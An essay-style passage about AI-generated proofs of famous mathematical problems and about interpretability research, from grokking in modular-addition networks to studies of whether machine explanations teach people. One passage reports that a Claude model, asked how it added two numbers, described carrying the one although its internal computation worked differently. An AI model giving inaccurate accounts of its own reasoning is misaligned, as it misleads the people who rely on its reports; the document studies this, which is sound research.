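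The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that such a flow can break down. The company used 10,000 AI agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes the solution as a vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite. An outside force acts on the fluid, which the official wording of the problem permits.

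OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a proof in Lean. De Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the Lean proof also passed checkers that community members had built. But in October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who studies the paper is therefore studying an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

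On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many had Lean proofs, and the company cautioned that the rest might contain errors. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results and says mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". A month later the Hindustan Times article described recent papers from AI companies as almost impenetrable.

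Another announcement shows the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically sound. OpenAI claimed a proof on 26 October and asked five outside physicists to assess it. They confirmed that the formal statement matched the problem, and on 10 November they accepted the proof, which is about a million lines of Lean. There is also a 1,147-page version in ordinary language. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" this version.

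Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, and their positions determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. A person who studied one line of the code a minute for eight hours a day would need 97 years to finish.

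The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof using four tests that Buzzard had published the week before. First, the statement had to be right, and it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so Alpöge hadn't written it himself. Second, dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Third, two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. Fourth, several separate checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with proofs that they can't accept anything false, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

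That is stronger evidence of correctness than most published theorems have. The Clay Mathematics Institute still won't award the prize until the proof has been published, two more years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments. He steered the search at first, but by the end Claude had far surpassed him.

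### Looking for ideas

In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, Campante asks a sharper version of Tymoczko's question, which is whether a theorem has been proved at all if no human can understand the proof. If several independent checkers agree that the proof is correct, it seems perverse to say that it hasn't. But Thurston asked whether mathematicians had gained any ideas, and a good sign of that is whether they can use something from the proof on a different problem.

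Early reactions to the Navier–Stokes result were discouraging. "So far it's been very difficult to really extract any human understanding," says James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, says the paper wasn't written for humans. In an October lecture, Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, argued that solving problems was only a means to wider ends. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* quotes him as calling further "blind optimization" of problem-solving harmful to mathematics. The same article reports a professor's view that OpenAI's model had solved whole research programmes before young researchers could adapt, which seems similar to what happened in foliations.

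But NPR spoke to mathematicians only two weeks after the announcement, which is little time to study 166 difficult pages. An older result shows what can happen when experts get a manageable proof and work through it. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an upper limit. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed the limit, using methods from a distant part of number theory. This is the geometry proof that Lean's users later struggled with.

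Nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the day of the announcement. Park reports that they had discussed, simplified and improved the argument. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the field's leading journal without hesitation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes another mathematician's praise for its "ingenious ideas". Will Sawin, one of the nine, wrote a separate paper the same month with an explicit version of the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that the proof has inspired further work. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but Sawin's paper is good evidence that people could build on the idea.

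When experts have traced the ideas in other AI proofs, they have often found human sources. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used language models to study a simpler, frictionless relative of the Navier–Stokes equations. Scientific American reports that they started from an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI announced ten results in August, and Scientific American found experts who said that two of the most exciting used recent human ideas without proper credit.

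That was embarrassing for OpenAI but reassuring about human understanding. In these cases the machines seem to have contributed sustained work more than concepts that people lack. But the sample is biased, because experts can most easily trace ideas they already know, and a proof with very strange ideas would be among the last anyone reported on.

The Riemann proof might be such a case. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing kinds. According to Understanding AI, the code is still too long and rough to tell whether it contains either. Researchers have begun turning it into shorter explanations.

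The length of a 17-million-line proof doesn't by itself show that people can't understand it. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had written a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long. Wiles's paper is 129 pages. At the same ratio, 17 million lines would correspond to about 170 pages. This comparison makes the human proof look shorter than it is, because Wiles could cite a large literature that Claude had to prove from scratch, but it still shows that the number of lines is a poor measure of the number of ideas.

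Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis without help from AI. Mathematicians are still working through it. If it holds up, the hypothesis will have a proof that one person could write, which would allow a more direct comparison with the 17 million lines.

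## Translating a network's own concepts: modular addition and after

Even a long proof sets out its reasoning, but a trained network consists only of weights. Interpretability research tries to work out what the network represents and how it computes its output. One of its first complete successes came in 2023, with a network trained only to do modular addition.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network to add modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. People add modulo 12 when they work out that three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Inputs from 0 to 112 give 12,769 possible pairs. The team trained the network on 30 percent of them and tested it on the rest.

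The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but with only one layer and about 226,000 weights. It received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. At first the network memorised the training sums and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. By then the network must have had a general method, and Nanda and colleagues set out to find it.

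### Adding with waves

The numbers from 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Each number's position is then an angle, described by its cosine and sine. The network stored each number this way on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, each number is k places round from the one before, so the angle for a number a is wa, where w = 2πk/113.

Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and two identities from school trigonometry do that:

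cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

score of c = sum, over the frequencies k, of strength of k × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when c is the correct remainder. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

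The same method is easier to follow modulo 7. To add 5 and 4, we need the remainder when 9 is divided by 7, which is 2. Here are the scores from waves of frequency 1 and 2, cos(2π(9 − c)/7) and cos(4π(9 − c)/7):

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
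| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Either wave alone would score the right answer highest, but adding them together gives it a much clearer lead. This matters more with 113 numbers, where a single wave would score the correct answer 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. If the network's five waves counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

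### Checking the translation

Many methods of addition give the same answers, so the formula could be correct even if the network didn't use it. Nanda and colleagues had to look for the formula in the network's weights and the activity of its units.

The table of numbers that the network used to represent its inputs could have held any pattern, but it contained six strong frequencies out of a possible 56, and five of these mattered in later steps. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple combination of waves at a single frequency. The team fitted the scoring formula to the network's scores by adjusting only the strengths of the five waves, and the formula accounted for 95 percent of the variation in more than 1.4 million scores.

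The researchers also altered the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores made the error much larger, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed the part of the middle layer's output that carried the cosines and sines of the five frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing. Keeping only the five frequencies in the final scores reduced the error by 70 percent.

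That last result is awkward for Weinberger and Schwartz, who expect a model's power to lie in what a simple summary leaves out. Here the summary did better than the model, and the detail it left out slightly hurt the model's performance. The gain was tiny in practice, since the network was already almost always right. Addition also has an exact and very short rule, while there may be none for telling a man's retina from a woman's.

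The network found a method of adding modulo 113 that few people would think of using for whole numbers, but it discovered no new fact, because people have long known how to do this addition. Nanda and colleagues could recognise the method because the pattern became simple when they applied the Fourier transform, a tool mathematicians already had for splitting a pattern into waves.

### The wrong tool

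Networks that multiply modulo a prime show what can happen without the right tool. Researchers had examined them with the same Fourier transform and found a jumble of all the frequencies. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this suggested that multiplication used a different and less interpretable method than addition.

The jumble came from the choice of transform. When the paper used a version of the Fourier transform designed for multiplication, a few clean frequencies appeared. The network was using logarithms to turn multiplication into addition, much as people once did with slide rules.

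This also works modulo 7. The powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 5 by 4, we look up their exponents, which are 5 and 4, and add them to get 9. The powers repeat after six steps, so 3⁹ leaves the same remainder as 3³, which is 6. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 5 × 4 is 20, which leaves 6 when divided by 7.

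People may therefore be able to understand a network that looks unreadable just by using a different branch of mathematics. In this case the branch already existed, but somebody had to think of trying it.

### Clocks and pizzas

Another network trained on the same sums may use a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method described above the Clock. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and varied how freely each could combine information from its two inputs. In the more restricted networks they found a second method, the Pizza, which they describe as "less intuitive, but comprehensible".

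A network using the Pizza method finds the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3. So does the midpoint between 2 and 4, and both pairs add up to 6. The numbers 7 and 11 add up to 18, which is also 6 modulo 12, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 9, opposite 3. Every pair whose answer is 6 has its midpoint on the line from 3 to 9, and every other answer has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer by determining which line the midpoint is on.

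The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 12 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. Using several circles avoids this problem, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues limited one of these networks to a single circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, compared with 91.4 percent when it used three.

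On each of that network's main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 percent.

Researchers now dispute whether these are really different methods. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) regard both as versions of one strategy, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates and the network picks the candidate that all the groups share. In the table for 5 + 4, the wave of frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, the wave of frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, and only 2 is in both groups.

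The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. McCracken and colleagues predicted from their theory that the number of frequencies a network needs would grow very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus, and their experimental results matched this prediction.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and claim that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded a network that Zhong's team had classed as a Clock and examined the signals reaching its middle layer. For each frequency, these signals formed the same flat disc as in a Pizza network.

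If they are right, Nanda and colleagues correctly described the circles at the start and the scoring formula at the end but misdescribed a step in between. An account of a network can therefore predict its scores closely, pass tests in which the network is deliberately damaged, and still be partly wrong. But all of these accounts use mathematics that a student could learn, so the dispute is no reason to think that people can't understand the network's method.

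### From one sum to a language model

Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use many more mechanisms. The language model in *City-Sized Minds* has 200 billion weights, nearly 900,000 times as many as their network.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how one of the company's Claude models answered particular prompts. By their own judgment, their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts themselves, and they said that even their successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

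One success involved ordinary addition. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the answer and another to calculate its last digit, 5, by addition modulo 10. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, which is a correct method taught in school but not what it had done.

A model's own words are therefore unreliable evidence of how it works, but researchers can look for the internal states that lead to those words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) does this with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, like those used in training, that shows how much a small change in each internal number changes each output. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* (2026) explains that the lens averages these effects over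 many contexts to find which concepts a model is "poised to verbalize".

Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations J-space. They compare it to the small part of human brain activity that people can report and reason with, while the rest goes on automatically. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place J-space in a band of the model's intermediate layers in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*. Both neuroscientists helped develop the theory of consciousness behind the comparison. They discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was still in progress, and it changed partly in response to their questions, so their commentary isn't entirely independent.

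Most of the processing lies outside J-space, but people may still be able to translate it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of the brain circuits that adjust a reader's posture. The reader can't observe these circuits from within, but a physiologist can study them and describe them in words. Similarly, the addition network could output only numbers, but people still worked out most of its method. J-space concerns what a model could report about itself, and researchers may be able to find out much more than that.

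Pierucci and colleagues describe a more direct way to measure how much is preserved in translation, called a natural language autoencoder. One program describes a model's internal state in words, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. A closer copy means the words captured more. A poor copy is harder to interpret, because the description might have been clumsy or the language might have lacked the necessary words.

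### Finding something without knowing what it means

Pierucci and colleagues think that some representations may never have a good translation. They distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers may be able to locate a pattern inside a model, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, all without knowing what it represents. AlphaZero's chess concepts had been identified but not interpreted when they were still only lists of numbers. A xeno-representation would remain uninterpreted because humans have no adequate concept for it.

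In one of their imaginary examples, the same feature responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late instruction that changes the result of a computer program. A person might call all of these overturned expectations, but that phrase would only approximate the more exact similarity the model was using.

In another example, Pierucci and colleagues ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. If a model represents each as a list of numbers, the two lists can be averaged, as can any two lists of the same length. They accept that this average means nothing unless the model uses it for something.

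They also ask why researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside models, such as sentiment, location and refusal. They compare this to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens in such a large universe. They answer that researchers mostly look for what they can already name, often starting from examples that people have labelled.

This is a fair criticism, and the search for the particle's mass in a physics network is an example of the problem. But the proposed test for xeno-representations has the opposite weakness. Researchers would look for patterns that recur reliably and affect behaviour but that nobody can describe well. The multiplication networks seemed to have patterns much like that until someone tried the right transform. A description may therefore fail more because of what people have tried so far than because of the limits of human concepts.

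### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect a gap. They define a property of a model's internal state as any way of dividing the possible states into those that have it and those that don't. If there are infinitely many states, there are more properties than finite descriptions.

The proof is Georg Cantor's. It starts with a list of all the finite descriptions, shortest first, and an endless series of different states. It then defines a new property, which the first state has exactly when the first description doesn't apply to it, the second state has exactly when the second description doesn't apply to it, and so on. This property disagrees with every description on the list about at least one state, so none of them describes it.

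Real networks store numbers with limited precision and have a finite number of states, but a similar gap remains. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible states. There are 2¹⁰²⁴, or more than 10³⁰⁸, ways to divide those states into ones that have a property and ones that don't. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are only about 10¹⁴⁸ descriptions of up to 100 characters, so almost none of these properties can have a description that short.

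But a network leaves almost all of these properties unused. Suppose another unit reads the ten units and switches on when a weighted sum of their values passes some threshold. Across all possible weights, such a unit can pick out at most 2¹⁰⁰ different properties, or about 10³⁰. Labels of 21 characters are enough to give each one its own name. A whole network's design and weights are likewise already a finite description of everything it computes.

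The argument also conflicts with the definition of a xeno-representation. Researchers must be able to locate one by following a procedure, and a written procedure is a finite description. The properties whose existence Cantor's proof guarantees have no finite description, so they can't be xeno-representations. Pierucci and colleagues are concerned with properties that people can identify but not interpret, and the counting argument shows only that some properties can't be identified.

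They call it "an empirical question" whether trained models use representations outside human concepts, and they don't claim that counting settles it. For real networks, they rely instead on a gap in complexity. A complete description may exist but be far too long to use, as with the 200-terabyte proof.

### The argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues for a stronger conclusion without counting anything: a language model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules can't capture. If readable rules could explain everything a language model does, they would amount to an expert system, a kind of program popular in the 1980s that engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down if–then rules. Expert systems turned out to be much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no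 such rules exist.

The argument depends on what counts as a readable rule. A language model's weights, with the instructions for using them, are already a set of rules as capable as the model. Cheng presumably means rules that a person could understand. But the history of expert systems covers only the rules that specialists managed to state in interviews. Someone studying a trained network may find others, such as the method of adding with five waves, which no interview would have revealed.

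Cheng also argues that rules can't capture skill. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*. Ding's best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and how far the blade has gone, and each of these affects the others. Cheng thinks words and formulas, which consist of separate symbols, can't in principle describe quantities that vary continuously and depend on one another.

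The two rules for a pendulum do that for its angle and velocity. A butcher's arm would need many more equations, perhaps too many for anyone to follow.

Cheng cites a more careful result from 2025, a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must differ from the model on some inputs. The theorem doesn't establish whether the explanation or the model is wrong on those inputs. Nanda and colleagues' formula, for example, differed from the network's scores and had a smaller error than the network did. Predicting every mistake a model makes requires the full detail, but someone who wants to learn about hearts or proteins may be better off without some of it.

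None of this shows that a language model's abilities have a short explanation. The failure of expert systems is a good reason to doubt that a few hundred if–then rules would be enough, and nobody has found anything better that covers a whole model.

### New words for machine concepts

If the problem is a missing concept, people might be able to learn it. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*, where English has one. English speakers can see the difference and can learn the words in a minute. Smell is harder because many people struggle to name odours at all. Researchers have still trained a network to place molecules that smell alike close together on a map, which is useful for several tasks even though many positions on it have no name.

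Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for such cases. Some would name human concepts that people want to teach to machines, and others would name machine concepts that people need to learn. Each word should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative. A printout of a unit's weights is not general enough, and "dynamic manoeuvres that span the board", the rough label for one of AlphaZero's chess plans, is arguably too vague.

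In one experiment, researchers added a made-up word to a language model's vocabulary to stand for a requirement about the length of an answer. They trained only the list of numbers that represents the word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They could then control how long the model's answers were by including the word in a prompt.

This shows that a single new word can give people a reliable way to control a model's behaviour. But people already understand length, so the experiment taught a human concept to a machine. Teaching people a machine's concept is harder. A word for one of Pierucci and colleagues' imagined features would let people refer to it, as "flaminess" does for the variables of a fire, but they would still have to learn when it applied.

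### When a concept is missing

A new word is most useful if people know where their existing concepts fall short. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect such gaps. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But when the traveller goes down into the ocean, both poles get closer at once. The traveller can't make sense of this without the concept of depth.

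Parisini and colleagues call this kind of contradiction frustration. It arises when two known concepts, A and B, and an unknown one, X, are related in ways that don't fit together. Write +1 for two concepts that tend to rise together and −1 for two that tend to move in opposite directions. There is frustration when

(A with B) ≠ (A with X) × (B with X)

For the traveller, one distance grows as the other shrinks, so the left side is −1. Depth reduces both, so the right side is (−1) × (−1), or +1.

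The researchers tested the idea on 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. They built a model that scored each headline for positive and negative feeling, then classified it as sarcastic or not using only those two scores. Positive and negative feeling usually move in opposite directions, but a strongly worded headline tends to score higher on both, so the missing concept was intensity.

A second model used all three concepts. The team compared both models with features that another program had extracted from the same headlines without labels. Positive and negative feeling conflicted less with those features in the second model, which included intensity. Adding that concept had changed how the model represented the other two and brought them closer to the machine's own features.

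The evidence is fairly weak. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0488), and it came from ten overlapping splits of the same data. A similar experiment with photographs of gulls and terns gave the same p-value, which is not very surprising because a test on ten pairs has a limited number of possible p-values.

The researchers also knew in advance which concept they had left out. With an unfamiliar network, a high frustration score would suggest that a concept was missing, but people would still have to work out which one. The human side of the comparison was also partly artificial, because another program produced the scores for positive and negative feeling. As in Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's experiment, the only learner was a model.

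## When an explanation is good enough: testing what the learner can do

The only learner in Parisini and colleagues' experiment was a model. Donald Michie, who wanted machines to teach people, defined three grades of machine learning in 1988. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. An ultra-strong learner teaches its rules to people, who must then do better at the task than people who studied the same data on their own.

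Most modern networks are weak learners by this standard. The ultra-strong criterion also needs a comparison group, which the study of grandmasters lacked.

For thirty years nobody had shown that a machine met it, according to Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, because nobody had a way to measure whether people understood a rule. The team borrowed one from schools, where a pupil reads a passage and then answers questions about it, including some that need inference. The researchers gave people a logical rule in place of the passage, and scored how well they applied it to new cases. Michie's criterion then comes down to a subtraction:

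effect of an explanation = average score with it − average score from examples alone

### Grandparents in disguise

The first experiment tested what makes a rule easy to use. Seventy-eight cognitive science students received a family tree and rules for four relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The relations had labels such as "p" instead of names. Under one rule, p holds between X and Y if X is a parent of some Z, and Z is a parent of Y. The students answered seven questions about each relation and tried to name it.

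On all four relations, students who found the right name scored higher than those who gave a wrong one. For "ancestor" they averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08. Having a name may help people use a rule, or people who understand a rule may find it easier to name. In a pilot study, some students wrote names beside the rules before answering without being asked, presumably because it helped.

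The length of the rules mattered less than one might expect. The rules for "great-grandparent" took eight lines in one version and three in another, but the shorter version gave only a marginal improvement, and only in one condition. The rules for "ancestor" took four lines, yet all the students together averaged about 4.2 on it, compared with about 6.2 on "great-grandparent". An ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor, so the rule refers to itself, which people find hard to follow. Everyone did "ancestor" last, though, so some may just have been tired.

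The second experiment tested Michie's criterion itself. Muggleton and colleagues' slides describe 43 participants, again cognitive science students. They saw facts about an imaginary chemistry, in which substances with names like "ab" and "ac" were linked by two kinds of relation. They also saw a few examples of pairs that did or didn't count as "exo". Participants couldn't work out what "exo" meant from the examples alone, but they could classify new pairs correctly when given the rule that a program called Metagol had learned.

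"Exo" was the grandparent relation with the names changed. The students had known the concept since childhood but failed to recognise it. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some concepts are hard for people to find but easy to understand once someone states them. This is good evidence that a machine can be useful as a teacher, but not that it can teach people a concept they lack.

### Three moves ahead

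A correct explanation can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) first tried to teach noughts and crosses, but most adults already played it well and a group of German school pupils seemed overwhelmed. So they disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets match the lines of noughts and crosses.

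A program had learned how to win from positions that need one, two or three more moves. Its rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks on a line whose third space is empty. In plain words, they say:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, chosen so that after your opponent blocks it you can win in two.

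Suppose you are playing ordinary noughts and crosses. You have crosses in the top-left and bottom-right corners, and your opponent has noughts in the centre and the top-right corner. A cross in the bottom-left corner blocks your opponent's diagonal. It also gives you two ways to win, down the left side and along the bottom, and your opponent can block only one of them.

The main comparison involved two groups of 29 people recruited online. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, saw the right answers to nine training examples, and then chose moves in 15 more positions. One group also received explanations of the examples, in words and pictures based on the program's rules. The explanations made no difference to one-move wins. They improved performance on two-move wins (p = 0.028) and reduced it on three-move wins (p = 0.005). With three comparisons, a strict correction would require p below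 about 0.017, so the evidence for harm is stronger than for benefit.

Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation has to fit a "cognitive window" with two limits. The first is that a rule helps only if applying it takes less effort than working without it. The researchers estimated effort by counting the symbols a computer would handle in applying the rule. Counting pairs saves a player from looking ahead through the opponent's replies, but people would make a winning move without being given the rule for a one-move win.

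The second limit is the number of rules a learner might have to choose between. In this program's language, each line of a rule follows one of four templates and has three places to fill, each with one of two terms. That allows 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible lines, so for a rule of n lines

number of possible rules = 32ⁿ

The two-move rule has two lines, so it is one of 1,024 possible rules. The three-move rule has seven lines when written out in full, so it is one of about 34 billion. People who remember only part of such a rule may play worse than if they had looked for a good move themselves. For example, someone might remember to make one pair but forget to check what happens after the block.

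This fits the results, but the researchers used written answers from the same study to work out how long a rule people could manage, so the harm isn't an independent test of that limit.

Those written answers also show that people could say little about what they were doing. When asked to describe their strategy in two-move positions, online participants who had seen explanations described it well in 2 of 37 answers, compared with 1 of 33 for those who hadn't. The researchers mostly asked about moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over, which must have lowered both figures. Still, people can evidently get better at a task, as Michie demanded, while being almost unable to explain why.

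One remedy for long rules is to teach them in pieces, as *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* suggested. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) applied the cognitive window to lessons given in sequence. These lessons helped people rediscover merge sort, which orders a list by sorting its halves and merging them.

### Language models as teachers

In these studies, experts worded the explanations, which takes a lot of work for every new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried using language models instead.

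The task was to find one faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good first test splits the suspects evenly. If a test will put the fault in one group with probability p and in the other with probability 1 − p, then

information gained = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight equally likely suspects, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single suspect from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits on average.

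A logic program learned this strategy from example circuits. Two language models trained on computer code translated its rules into English, and a third model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combined their versions into one explanation. DeepSeek R1, Claude and o3-mini, which was used only for scoring, then scored the explanations. The researchers chose the final texts from the top-scoring quarter after checking them for errors.

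The trial's analysis included 144 people. Forty learned from practice with feedback, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. Each person then chose first tests for five circuits, five networks of water pipes with a blockage, and five searches for a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three, so the pipes and lists tested whether people could transfer it. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three kinds of problem.

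This result doesn't rule out a small benefit, and the models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may teach better. Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those who read the experts' texts did better on the circuits than both other groups. The researchers found this by dividing up the participants after the planned analysis had found nothing, so it is only a hint of what might work and needs a new trial. They suspect the models' explanations were too long for the task. The experts' texts were brief and focused on the decision people had to make.

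The models that acted as judges rated the language models' explanations of the Island Game and merge sort above the experts' earlier versions. They marked the experts' versions down as inaccessible and lacking in educational value, although some of these had already helped people learn. The judges also gave high scores to some explanations of the circuits that contained a serious error, and the researchers had to remove those explanations.

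### Other tests of understanding

Michie's test requires people to perform better, but philosophers of science usually ask for more than performance. On Henk de Regt's account, as Boge and de Regt set it out, scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, fits the evidence and doesn't contradict itself. One sign of an intelligible theory is that scientists can see its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. For example, a physicist can tell that a longer pendulum swings more slowly before working out by how much. Someone who had only the scrambled variables u and v could calculate the same motion but wouldn't see how the pendulum's length affects it.

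In 2022 Mario Krenn and colleagues applied a similar standard to machines and proposed a test of whether a machine can pass on its understanding. The machine teaches a student, and a referee questions both of them separately. The machine passes if the referee finds the two sets of explanations equally good. In 2024 Kristian Barman, de Regt and colleagues proposed measuring understanding with increasingly difficult questions. The easiest require facts, the next require explanations, and the hardest require working out what would happen if circumstances changed.

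Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest a more direct test of whether someone has learned a machine's concept. The person predicts how the machine will classify new examples. For a chess concept, for instance, a player would say whether it applied to unfamiliar positions, and the researchers would compare the answers with the machine's. If they couldn't get the machine's answers, they would check whether the player's rating rose, which is close to Michie's test.

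These standards can give different results. Suppose a network predicts which apples in a warehouse will rot within a month. It uses several measurements of each apple. It also uses the colour of the crate, because the blue crates happen to stand against a damp wall.

Anna has memorised a formula that gives the same results as the network. She has to work through the formula for every apple, and can't tell beforehand whether a softer apple will score higher or lower. Ben has never seen the formula, but a botanist has taught him that mould needs damp and gets in through soft skin.

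| Test | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Michie: sorts new apples better than someone who saw only examples | Yes | No |
| De Regt: sees a theory's consequences without calculating | No | Yes |
| Barman: can say what would change if the wall were dry | No | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues: predicts the network's verdicts | Yes | No |
| Krenn: learned it from the machine | No, people wrote the formula | No, a botanist taught him |

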